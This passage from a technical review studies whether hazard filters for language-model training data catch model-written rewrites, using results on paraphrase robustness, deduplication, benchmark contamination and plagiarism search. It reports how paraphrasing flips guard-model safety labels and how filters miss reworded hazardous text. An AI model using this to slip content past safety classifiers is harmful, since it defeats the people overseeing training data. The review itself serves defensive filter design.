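| Classifier | Original text | Reworded by GPT | Reworded by Llama | Reworded by Pegasus |
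|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Llama, a larger language model | 93.9% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 92.0% | 90.3% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| Support vector machine on weighted word counts | 92.1% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 86.4% |
| Decision tree on word counts | 85.6% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 80.4% |

The support vector machine lost about as much as BERT, even though it doesn't use word order or context. This suggests that ordinary paraphrase leaves much of a text's vocabulary in place, which is mildly good news for filters that need little compute, such as fastText. Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model, caused the largest losses for most classifiers. Its paraphrases also strayed furthest from the original meaning by the study's similarity measure, so part of the drop may reflect their poor quality.

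These recall figures are averages over true and false claims, so they don't show how many of the extra errors were false claims that a classifier accepted as true. The task also differs from hazard filtering, because true and false claims about COVID-19 share a subject and a classifier has to separate them by subtler signs, such as tone. In one example, Llama rewrote a wary sentence about hoaxes as a cheerful tip on checking facts, and BERT's label changed from false to true. A hazard classifier mainly separates subjects, so a change of tone should affect it less.

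Das and Dodge found no consistent drop in accuracy on a second dataset, which sorts politicians' statements into six grades of truthfulness. The classifiers labeled only about a quarter of the original statements correctly, so they had little accuracy to lose.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models, which are classifiers that check a chatbot's answers for harmful content, on short responses paraphrased by a small model. Between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard model had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard model, had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Among responses confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that changed the rating.

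These percentages count the responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the label, so they rise with the number of paraphrases and can overstate the loss of recall. For example, if each response had ten paraphrases, and each paraphrase independently had a 7% chance of changing the label, 52% of responses would fail, but recall on paraphrases would have fallen by only 7 points. Rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that the confidently unsafe groups may have been very small. The same model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning enough to make the new label correct.

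The texts were also much shorter than most web documents. Changing a few words in a one-sentence response can remove most of the evidence, while a long article repeats its subject in every paragraph. The guard models switched labels at a score of 0.5. *Deep Ignorance* used a much lower threshold, which may let a hazardous document's score fall further before the filter misses it, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable.

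Pinneri and Louizos also reduced the problem by training the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. The share of confidently unsafe responses whose label changed at least once fell to about 10% on average for the larger models and 7% for the smaller ones, and accuracy on a separate safety test mostly rose. Some of the gain carried over to styles not included in the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger version of Llama Guard, the rate on these styles fell from 58% to 37%. But the share of safe responses whose label could flip to unsafe after a change of style rose from 6% to 10%, which would make a filter remove more harmless documents.

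A smaller piece of evidence suggests that classifiers' ratings change little when text is reworded. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) reports that open language models rated sensitive sentences about as sensitive after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them. However, even the best classifier in the study had an F1 score of only 0.53 against expert labels, so consistent ratings could still be wrong for both versions.

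These results suggest that when a model closely restates a long technical document, a filter is more likely to lose a few points of recall than most of its recall. This is an extrapolation because the results come from other subjects, and it is weakest for short texts and for rewrites aimed at a different audience.

### Model-written test documents and real web pages

Rewrites are model-written, and classifiers often handle model-written text differently from human writing. The clearest example is the experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which the classifier that did best on model-written test documents did not do best on a real corpus.

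Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Adding the top-scoring prompted classifier as a second step eliminated that reduction and left accuracy slightly above 33.7%. The slight increase may be noise, since each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 0.4 points, but the loss of the 2.9-point reduction is harder to attribute to noise.

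Chen and colleagues suspect a distribution shift, in which the test documents differ systematically from real ones. The test set consists of exam-style answers, which stay on their subject and all come from much the same writer. A real web page may mention a dangerous subject in passing, bury it in a long discussion of something else, or leave out background that an exam answer would spell out. A filter can therefore classify the test set almost perfectly and still do badly on real web pages.

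Another possible explanation the team offers is that harm is too nuanced to specify well in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn the nuances from examples. The two explanations could both be true. Neither establishes how many hazardous documents the two-step filter missed, because the experiment measured what the trained models knew, not recall on web pages.

Two studies of other classifiers found a gap in the same direction. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) ran hate-speech classifiers on text from six language models and on human-written posts. F1 scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 on text from GPT-3.5 and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the human-written posts. The posts came from a different dataset and were not the originals of the model-written texts, so the gap reflects differences in content as well as authorship. Scores also varied greatly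 between language models, and those on text from OPT, an older model, were nearly as low as those on human writing.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a detector for malicious instructions hidden in text that AI agents read. Its recall was 86.2% on original malicious records, 97.0% on transformed records and 99.9% on synthetic ones. The overall recall of 94.8% depended on how many records of each kind the test included, as would any single recall figure for a hazard classifier tested on a mixture of papers and rewrites.

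Given these results, a hazard classifier might do better on rewrites than on originals. Models tend to write clean, explicit prose, and if the classifier was also trained on model-written examples, a rewrite may resemble its training data more closely than the original does. But a rewrite takes its content from a real document, including whatever made that document hard to classify. It falls somewhere between a synthetic exam answer and a web page, and we can't tell from a high score on synthetic documents which it resembles more.

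The choice of test documents can also hide losses in recall. *DETER* notes that the classifier that filtered its training data also sorted some of its test documents, so the filter and the test may miss the same hazardous documents. A developer who used a hazard classifier to collect rewrites from the web, and then measured its recall on them, would repeat the problem that *Deep Ignorance* had with its blocklist-selected web pages. Rewriting papers that experts have already labelled avoids this, because the developer knows which papers are hazardous before any classifier scores them.

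## Does duplicate removal catch reworded copies?

Developers already remove duplicates from a corpus, because repeated text wastes computation and makes a model more likely to memorise it. Duplicate removal could also catch rewrites that a hazard filter misses, but the standard methods look for shared wording and miss nearly all thorough rewrites. Methods that compare meaning catch many more, though they also match documents that are merely about the same topic.

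Whether duplicate removal catches a rewrite also depends on how the developer applies it. The method keeps one document from each group of matches. If the hazard filter has already removed the original, a rewrite has nothing left in the corpus to match. If duplicate removal runs first, it may discard the original and keep the rewrite, and the filter then scores only the rewrite. To catch rewrites, the developer has to include the removed documents in the comparison and delete every match instead of keeping one.

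Decontamination is similar to duplicate removal. Developers search the training data for questions from benchmarks, the public tests they will later use to score the model. Most measurements of how well these methods handle rewording come from decontamination.

### Shared runs of words

The oldest method, n-gram overlap, looks for runs of n words or characters that appear in both of two texts. The table shows the results for three sentences about bread, using runs of three words.

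| Version | Sentence | Runs shared with the original | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bread dough rises because yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide gas | 9 of 9 | 1 |
| One word changed | Bread dough rises because yeast converts sugar into carbon dioxide gas | 6 of 9 | 0.5 |
| Rewrite | Yeast feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide, which makes dough rise | 0 of 9 | 0 |

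Jaccard similarity is the number of runs that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct runs across both texts. The original and the lightly edited version share six runs out of 12 distinct ones, which gives 0.5. Changing a single word removed the three runs that contained it. The rewrite keeps five of the original's words ("yeast", "sugar", "carbon", "dioxide" and "dough"), but never three in a row.

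In decontamination, developers usually count two texts as a match if they share one long run of text. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's used runs of 50 characters. This rule can still catch long documents after light editing. If an editor changes one word in ten at random, about a quarter of all 13-word runs survive, so a long paper will still contain many. If a model changes half the words, only about one run in 8,000 survives, and a 5,000-word paper would on average contain less than one. Real rewrites don't change words at random, and a quotation or the title of a cited work may survive whole. But matching on a cited title would also flag every other paper that cites the same work.

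### How MinHash finds near-copies

Comparing every pair of documents in a web corpus would take too long, so developers estimate Jaccard similarity with a shortcut called MinHash. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, gives a typical set-up.

Software lists every five-word run in each document, uses a hash function to turn each run into an effectively random number, and records the smallest number for each document. Each distinct run in a pair of documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. The two documents have the same minimum only if they share that run, so the chance of a match equals their Jaccard similarity, which is the fraction of their distinct runs that appear in both. The software repeats this with 64 hash functions, and the share of matching minimums estimates the similarity.

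To avoid checking every pair, the software splits each document's 64 numbers into eight bands of eight and compares two documents only if all eight numbers match in at least one band. For a pair with Jaccard similarity J, the chance of being compared is 1 − (1 − J⁸)⁸. This is 99% when J is 0.9, 77% when J is 0.8 (the threshold for a duplicate), and about one in a billion when J is 0.06.

The value of 0.06 is realistic for a rewrite. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested MinHash on 200 news articles, which makes it the closest test to whole documents. The researchers made an edited reprint of each article by removing the agency credit and first line and cutting the last 30%. They also had three language models rewrite each article while keeping its facts, names and numbers. At a fairly lenient threshold of 0.6, MinHash linked 92% of the edited reprints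 to their originals but none of the models' rewrites. The rewrites had a median Jaccard similarity to their originals of between 0.04 and 0.06.

Jaccard similarity is also lower when documents differ in length. A 200-word passage copied word for word from a 5,000-word paper has a similarity of only about 0.04 to the whole paper, so MinHash misses it as well. *Wieszcz-XIX* ran a separate test for partial copies after MinHash and found that about 6% of 2,944 documents sampled for testing had at least half their content in the training data.

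Large projects still rely on matching words. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes three stages of duplicate removal. Exact matching removed 66% of the documents, MinHash removed about a quarter of those left, and a final stage cut out repeated boilerplate. Some developers run MinHash on characters instead. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses runs of five characters, which can match inside single words and so should tolerate more rewording, but it keeps the threshold at 0.8. These settings are suited to removing the huge number of near-identical pages on the web, but they were never meant to find a paper restated as a blog post.

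### Comparing meaning

An embedding can match the bread rewrite to its original even though the two share no run of three words. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method that uses embeddings to remove semantic duplicates, which are texts with the same relevant content in different wording.

SemDeDup computes an embedding for every document and sorts the embeddings into clusters of similar documents (11,000 in the team's experiments on web text). It then computes the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster, treats pairs above a chosen threshold as duplicates, and keeps one document from each group of duplicates. NVIDIA includes the same steps in its current tools for preparing training data. Clustering keeps the number of comparisons manageable, but the software never compares a rewrite with its original if the two fall into different clusters.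 That could happen when a model turns a technical paper into a page for patients.

The method's matches depend on the threshold. A sentence like "Dough rises faster in a warm kitchen because yeast is more active" would probably also have an embedding close to that of the original bread sentence, although it states a different fact. The method might miss the rewrite if the threshold is strict, or match both the rewrite and this sentence if it is loose.

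Abbas and colleagues chose their threshold to get a dataset of a particular size and did not measure recall on known duplicates. With a strict threshold, SemDeDup mostly found templated pages that differed in a few words, such as a place name. With a looser one, it also removed different advertisements for Nike shoes. Removing either kind does little harm when the goal is efficient training, but a hazard filter that matched biology papers this loosely would remove much of the legitimate research near a hazardous topic.

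According to *CuraWeb* (2026), later methods often use a fixed similarity threshold such as 0.95. The paper describes a softer rule for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00, meant to keep more useful technical documents. Many rewrites would probably fall below 0.95. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports an average similarity of just over 0.93 between original documents and a model's rephrased versions. Nguyen and colleagues found even lower similarity for the freer rewrites made with ReWire. A search for hazardous rewrites would need a lower threshold than ordinary duplicate removal, so it would also match more harmless documents.

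A threshold also can't be copied from one project to another without checking it. A cosine similarity of 0.9 can mean a near-copy with one embedding model and a shared topic with another. Corpus size matters too. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) embedded 192 million educational web pages and measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour. The similarity rose as they added pages, and beyond about ten million pages it rose faster than the trend from smaller samples predicted. In a corpus made entirely of ReWire's rewrites, this acceleration began at about a tenth of that size. A threshold that produces few matches in a small trial may therefore produce many more in the full corpus.

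### Rephrased exam questions

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first widely used comparison of these methods on model-written paraphrases. The researchers took questions in three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and built 200 pairs per subject. Half paired a question with its rephrased version, and the rest paired questions at random. The table gives F1 scores for the questions rephrased in English.

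| Method | Abstract algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 10 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from the Multi-QA model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embeddings from a multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embedding search, then a language-model judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The zeros are partly a result of the test's design, because the team screened the rephrased questions so that overlap tests would miss them. They show that such paraphrases exist, but not how often an ordinary paraphrase escapes detection. Word overlap also produced false alarms. On exact copies of the US history questions, it had an F1 of 0.816, which implies that it wrongly matched about 45 of the 100 random pairs if it caught every copy. Multiple-choice questions often share instructions or lists of options, which can cause false matches.

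Judging by its scores, the multilingual model caught about 97 of the 100 rephrased sociology questions but only about six of those in US history, although the threshold was 0.5 in all three subjects. Yang and colleagues found no single threshold that suited every subject. With embeddings, a threshold of 0.8 would work well for algebra but miss rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 would produce many false matches in algebra.

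The best method used embeddings only to collect the most similar candidates, then used a strong language model such as GPT-4 to decide whether each candidate restated the question. It was the only method to score at least 0.94 in every subject, though embeddings alone did slightly better in algebra and sociology. It also scored at least 0.95 on questions translated into Chinese, while the Multi-QA embeddings scored no more than 0.18.

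These scores are too optimistic for a web corpus. It is easy to tell a paraphrase from a random question, but a real search has to tell it from the most similar of many millions of documents. Half of the test pairs were true matches, while in a web corpus very few would be. If each removed document were compared with a billion others, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false matches per removed document.

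Paraphrased benchmark questions also end up in training data by accident. In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 model-written examples, the team's method found restatements of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

Training on the rephrased questions raised a small Llama 2 model's score on MMLU from 45.3% to as much as 88.5%. It raised a larger version's score on GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, from 28.7% to 95.3%.

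### Semantic duplicates in a real training corpus

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates in the data used to train Olmo 3. They searched a 1% sample of its pretraining data and all the post-training data, the smaller collection used afterwards to teach the model to follow instructions. Embedding this text, about 260 gigabytes, took two days on eight high-end processors.

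Two of the benchmarks were MBPP, which has short Python problems for beginners, and CodeForces, which has longer competition programming problems. For each problem, the team ranked the training texts by cosine similarity to it, took candidates from the top 0.1%, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, then checked the pairs Flash had flagged. All of the MBPP problems and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate.

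The team then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the share of pairs that each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's test for 50 shared characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's test for 13 shared words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
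| MinHash at 0.8, plus a 13-word test | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Embeddings from a code model, at 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Nearly all the methods match wording, and the one embedding method used a model made for program code, so the table doesn't show how well general text embeddings would work. The selection of pairs also lowers the figures, because the Olmo team had already run its own decontamination, which probably removed some of the easiest duplicates to find before the search began.

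Embedding similarity helped identify duplicates but was not reliable on its own. The judge classified almost no candidates with a similarity below 0.35 as duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60 to 85% above 0.8. A developer who deleted everything above 0.8 would therefore remove many texts that only resembled a benchmark problem, and would still miss the duplicates that scored lower.

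All these figures depend on the judge. The team compared the judge's labels with their own on 190 pairs. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that the team considered equivalent or nearly identical. It did worse when the training text covered a broader problem that included the benchmark problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, depending on the type.

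Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their counts are underestimates. That is likely for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates. It is less certain for CodeForces, where duplicates were much rarer. Mislabeling even a small share of the many non-duplicates there could add a noticeable number of false duplicates. The second check should have removed some of these, but 190 pairs are too few to measure an error rate well below 1%.

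The team also trained smaller open models on the judge's labels, to replace the judge at lower cost. These models had 84% recall on CodeForces and 89% on MBPP, with 97 to 98% precision. A quarter of the test pairs were duplicates, so precision would be lower in a corpus where duplicates are rare.

### What the duplicates taught the model

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether semantic duplicates matter for training. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained it further) on a small dataset of duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the training examples.

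The effect was largest for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries solvable by reasoning. Accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves, whether the model had trained on exact copies or semantic duplicates. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on the half they covered and 7.2 points on the other half, while exact copies raised it by 16.6 and 2.4 points. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by almost nine points. But ZebraLogic is a poor test because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half of its puzzles.

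Training on texts that were similar to the benchmark questions but not duplicates did not clearly improve accuracy. On MuSR, accuracy was 66.0% before this training, and 68.6% with one set of texts and 65.3% with another. On MBPP it rose from 46.4% to 48.8%, which is within the margin of error, and on ZebraLogic it fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. The team concludes that a shared topic alone doesn't explain the gains from duplicates. The MuSR result is weak evidence for this, because the closest texts in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4 and were not much like the mysteries. MBPP is the fairer test because its closest texts were much more similar to the questions.

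A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplicates. The team estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem, and applied that rate to MuSR. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data than the same models trained only on ordinary examples. The rate is realistic for each mystery, but covering all 125 made duplicates 5% of the training set. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

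The gains on questions without duplicates suggest that the models learned how to solve a type of problem. A hazardous document might instead supply particular facts, and testing whether a model learns those facts from a rewrite would require different experiments.

### From short problems to long papers

Both kinds of method might do better on biology papers than on programming problems, which are much shorter. An MBPP task can be as short as "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere", which has too few words to contain a 13-word run. A long paper has thousands of runs that could match, and its embedding draws on much more text.

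The definition of a duplicate differs even more. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the benchmark problem, even if its author had never seen that problem. Of the duplicates they found for CodeForces, 63% were different problems with the same underlying algorithm, 10% were paraphrases in the same language, and 15% were almost word-for-word restatements. For MBPP, the figures were 43%, 19% and 2%. A search for rewrites would not be expected to match two independent papers that use the same method.

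The low removal rates therefore understate how well the methods would do on faithful rewrites, but the same figures put an upper limit on the difference. Paraphrases and close restatements together made up about 25% of the CodeForces duplicates and 21% of the MBPP duplicates. Even if every pair that the combined methods removed had been one of these, the methods would have caught about 43% of them for CodeForces and 3% for MBPP, assuming that the sorted pairs are typical. MinHash also found no matches among 600 rewrites of whole news articles, so greater length does not help it once a model has reworded the entire text.

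Embeddings seem to work better with longer texts and the right training. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) compared embeddings with MinHash on 20th-century American newspaper articles, in which assistants had identified by hand every copy of the same agency story. Editors had shortened many of the copies, and scanning had added errors, so 19% of the matching pairs shared no run of ten words. An embedding model trained on such pairs scored 91.5 for agreement with the hand-made groups, where 100 is perfect. MinHash scored 73.7, and an embedding model without this training scored 70. A developer who wants to find rewrites of technical papers may therefore need to train the embedding model on examples of such rewrites.

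When Silcock and colleagues applied their trained model to patents from the web, it found many duplicates that MinHash had missed, often because of machine translation. In a sample of these extra groups of duplicates, 4% were false matches, compared with 20% for online news, where updated versions of a story caused many of the errors. This is encouraging for scientific papers, which are also long and technical, but a translated patent follows its original far more closely than a popular summary follows a paper. The model processed only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it could miss a page that restates a paper after a long introduction.

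The hardest part is telling a rewrite from an independent document on the same subject. Metales and colleagues compared the model-written rewrites with 100 reports that other journalists had written independently about the same event. These reports were nearly as similar to the original article as the rewrites were, as measured by embeddings. The best embedding model still ranked rewrites above independent reports almost every time, but so did a simple comparison of weighted word counts. Word counts work because a rewrite keeps many of the original's words, as in the bread example.

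The team's own test measures how many of a report's named people, places and organisations are missing from the earlier article. It did about as well on the model-written rewrites, but detected only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one. Like those real articles, many pages based on a removed paper won't be faithful restatements made for an experiment.

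## Can a search against the removed documents find their rewrites?

A developer who keeps the documents that a hazard filter removes can compare every crawled page with them. A close match would mark the page as a suspected rewrite, even if the filter had given it a low score.

No published study appears to have tried this with hazardous text, but plagiarism researchers have tested nearly the same task on scientific papers. In their tests, a good search found most of the sources of a model-written paper. They measured false positives much less well, and these matter as much as recall in a corpus of hundreds of millions of pages.

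The most relevant tests come from PAN, a workshop series that has run competitions in text forensics since 2007. Its organisers revived their plagiarism competition in 2025, this time using language models to paraphrase the text.

### Paraphrased paragraphs in a known pair of papers

In the 2025 competition, each system received two papers and had to find the paragraphs in one that restated paragraphs in the other. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues built the 78,038 pairs by matching each of a set of papers from the repository arXiv with a paper on a similar subject (*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, 2025). In 69% of the pairs, they replaced at least a fifth of the second paper's paragraphs with paragraphs from the first that one of three language models had paraphrased. The other pairs contained no copying, but in most of them a model had paraphrased some of the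 second paper's own paragraphs, to test whether systems mistake model-written text for copied text.

The organisers also ran most of the systems on PAN's 2012 dataset. The table shows some of the results, averaged so that short passages count as much as long ones.

| Method | Recall, 2025 data | Precision, 2025 data | Recall, 2012 data | Precision, 2012 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings of paragraphs | 83% | 45% | 42% | 44% |
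| Qwen2 embeddings of paragraphs | 54% | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Foshan University's embeddings of sentences | 56% | 21% | 4% | 2% |
| Overlapping runs of words | 5% | 54% | 24% | 93% |

Linq-Embed-Mistral, an embedding model made for text search, found far more of the paraphrased text than word overlap did, but more than half of what it flagged was wrong. Most methods did much worse on the older data than on the 2025 data, partly because the embedding baselines compare whole paragraphs and the older plagiarism often involved shorter passages. Foshan University's system compared sentences, but its recall still fell from 56% to 4%. It used a similarity threshold chosen on the 2025 data, and such thresholds often fail on new text.

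Recall also depended on how thoroughly a model had reworded a paragraph. The organisers used three degrees of paraphrase. Almost every method did best on the lightest and all did worst on the heaviest, although the differences were small for some systems. About 60% of the paragraphs were paraphrased lightly and 10% heavily, so the overall figures mainly reflect performance on lightly reworded text.

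Two of the baselines, which used Qwen2 and Llama embeddings, flagged a paper's own paraphrased paragraphs more often than copied ones. For Llama the rate was about twice as high. The organisers had deliberately paired similar papers, and they suspect that the embeddings therefore could not distinguish copying from a shared subject.

### Searching 100,000 papers for the sources

The 2025 systems were given the right source, but systems in the 2026 competition had to find the sources in a collection of 100,000 papers. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model made the 200 test papers. The model combined two real papers into a new one, then usually merged the result with a third and sometimes a fourth. For each test paper, the competing systems returned a list of candidate sources, with the most likely first.

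| Method | Sources found in the top 10 | Sources found in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Team JLP: BM25 and embeddings, one sentence at a time | 85% | 96% |
| Team ENGsTF: BM25 and embeddings, then a second model to reorder the list | 67% | 84% |
| BM25 | 58% | 78% |
| Linq embeddings | 45% | 73% |
| Matching numbers | 17% | 22% |

BM25, a standard formula for word-based search, beat the embedding model that had done best the year before. The last method in the table matches documents only by the numbers they share, which models rarely change when they paraphrase. It ranked 17% of the sources in its top ten results, compared with about 0.01% for ten papers picked at random.

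A filter may not need to find every source. If a page merges three removed papers, finding any one of them is enough to flag the page, so the competition's mean reciprocal rank is the more useful measure here. A system scores 1 on a test paper if a true source is first in its list, ½ if the first true source is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. Team JLP averaged 0.976. Since any lower rank scores at most ½, a true source must have come first for at least 95% of the test papers. For BM25 alone, which averaged 0.832, the same reasoning gives at least 66%.

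When a page merges one removed paper with several harmless ones, the search has to find the removed paper, not just any of the sources. Many systems found the last paper merged but neither of the first two, which had less influence on the final text. Team JLP's system mostly avoided this problem.

### Why word-based search works on technical text

BM25 ignores word order. It adds up a score for each word that the query (here, the suspicious page) shares with a document in the collection. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, give the usual formula, in which each shared word contributes the product of two quantities:

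rarity = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

frequency = 2.2f / (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75L))

N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. The word occurs f times in the document being scored, and L is that document's length divided by the average length. Their version counts a word every time it appears in the query.

In a collection of 100,000 papers, a word found in half of them has a rarity of 0.69, while a word found in only 50 has a rarity of 7.6. A match on the rare word therefore counts about 11 times as much as a match on the common one. Repeating a word within a paper has less effect. In a paper of average length, ten occurrences count less than twice as much as one.

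Giving rare words more weight suits technical text, whose rarest words are often specialist terms. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think BM25 did well because such terms often survive even heavy paraphrasing. In the rewritten sentence about bread, BM25 would count each of the five words kept from the original. In a collection of biology papers, "yeast" might be too common to help much, whereas the name of a particular strain could almost identify the source by itself.

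BM25 uses every word in the removed document, unlike a keyword blocklist, so it can combine many weak clues. A plain-language rewrite weakens both methods, and a translation would leave BM25 with little to match except names and numbers.

### One sentence at a time

BM25 outperformed embeddings partly because the organisers compared whole documents in both baselines. A single embedding for a whole paper blends all its topics, so when a paper merges several sources, its embedding may not be close to that of any one source.

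Team JLP used each sentence of the suspicious paper as a separate query and combined the rankings. Single sentences worked better than longer passages or the full document. Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 2026 data, in which they counted 86,822 candidate papers. Searching by sentence raised the share of sources ranked in the top ten from 52% to 60% for BM25 and from 52% to 73% for BGE-M3, another embedding model. Linq reached 84% when it compared sentences with sections of the source papers, nearly twice the organisers' figure for whole documents.

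Embeddings can therefore beat BM25 on technical text if the search divides documents into small enough pieces. Combining the two still helps, because they miss different sources. ENGsTF's weaker embedding system found 43% of the sources in its top ten results by itself, and 61% when combined with BM25. Adding a more elaborate model doesn't always help. When the team used one to reorder the list from its best combination, the share fell from 65% to 57%. It rose to 67% only when the team blended the old and new scores.

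### A less controlled test

Greiner-Petter and colleagues also made a second dataset with fewer controls. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote each new paper in a single step from three source papers. The organisers removed faulty outputs, which left 543 papers, but did no further quality checks.

On these papers, BM25 found 55% of the sources in its top ten and 73% in its top 100, slightly less than before. The Linq baseline improved to 53% and 79%. ENGsTF's combination of BM25 with an embedding model called E5 reached 77% and 93%, up from 61% and 82%. The organisers could not test the winning system because its team, JLP, had not submitted its code.

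Mean reciprocal rank fell for nearly every system, even where recall rose, and BM25's fell from 0.83 to 0.57. Scores were also more uneven, and for many papers no system found anything. The organisers suspect that the model sometimes ignored a source or invented its content, and they could not guarantee that every paper still contained traceable material. A filter does not need to catch a page that keeps nothing from a removed document, because that page is not a rewrite. But the dataset does not separate papers with no traceable material from those whose sources are present but hard to find, so its recall figures are probably too low by an unknown amount.

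### Does the source help to predict the page?

Similarity alone cannot establish that one text comes from another. Guo and colleagues propose a more direct test, source-conditioned description-length gain (SCDG). A language model assigns each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. The test computes these probabilities for the suspicious text twice, first by itself and then with the candidate source placed before it. If the text restates the source, its tokens should be easier to predict the second time.

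The gain for each token is

ln(probability with the source / probability without the source).

Suppose the model gives a particular chemical name a probability of 1% without the source and 50% with it. The gain is ln 50, or about 3.9. SCDG averages these gains over the whole text, or over the tokens with the largest gains when only a few passages might be copied. "Description length" is the number of bits needed to store a text, which falls as the text becomes more predictable.

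Guo and colleagues checked that the gain reflects copying by taking 300 pairs from the 2025 competition and replacing parts of the copied source passage with unrelated news text. As they restored more of the source passage, the gain on copied text rose steadily, while the gain on new text stayed close to zero.

They then tested whether SCDG could separate copied from uncopied pairs. With Llama 3.1 8B as the predicting model, it caught 97% of copied pairs and wrongly flagged 20% of uncopied ones. At a setting that caught about 95% of copied pairs, BM25 wrongly flagged 76% of uncopied ones and Linq embeddings 66%. In the 2026 search task, SCDG reordered the top 1,000 candidates from a combined search, which raised the share of sources ranked in the top ten from 86% to 90%. This is higher than team JLP's result, but Guo and colleagues chose their settings using 160 of the 200 test papers.

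A 20% false-alarm rate is still very high for a web corpus. *Beyond Representational Similarity* also reports a rate of 0.125% on pairs of news articles about the same event, using a small classifier based on three summaries of the token gains. The table compares this version with others. Its middle column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Copied pairs of papers caught | Uncopied pairs of papers flagged | Same-event news pairs flagged |
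|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94% | 69% | 71% |
| Shared runs of four words | 94% | 34% | 32% |
| SCDG, average gain | 85% | 13% | 63% |
| SCDG, share of tokens with a positive gain | 81% | 29% | 9% |
| SCDG, classifier on three summaries | 83% | 41% | 0.125% |

The classifier that flagged almost no news pairs wrongly flagged about 41% of the uncopied pairs of scientific papers. Its training data included 6,400 news pairs labelled as uncopied, so it may partly have learned what token gains look like in news. The 0.125% rate is also based on only two flagged pairs out of 1,600, and nobody had checked whether any of the news articles copied from each other. The rates in the middle column are a better guide for a search against biology papers.

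Asking a language model whether one paper plagiarized another did not work for Guo and colleagues, who used Llama 3 8B, a small model. It labeled nearly every pair of papers as plagiarism, however they phrased the question. Stronger models did far better at judging benchmark questions, which are much shorter than papers.

### From a competition to a filter

The 2026 test papers were easier to trace than a random sample of model-written papers would have been. Of 1,000 attempts, 898 produced usable papers. The organisers dropped the shortest 30% or so, then had two language models score the rest, partly on how many searchable clues to the sources they contained. A third model picked the final 200, favouring papers with recoverable traces but avoiding those whose sources were too obvious. Even so, one of the 200 had no visible connection to its sources. It discussed digital health tools, but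 one of its sources was about making videos from stories and another was about image recognition.

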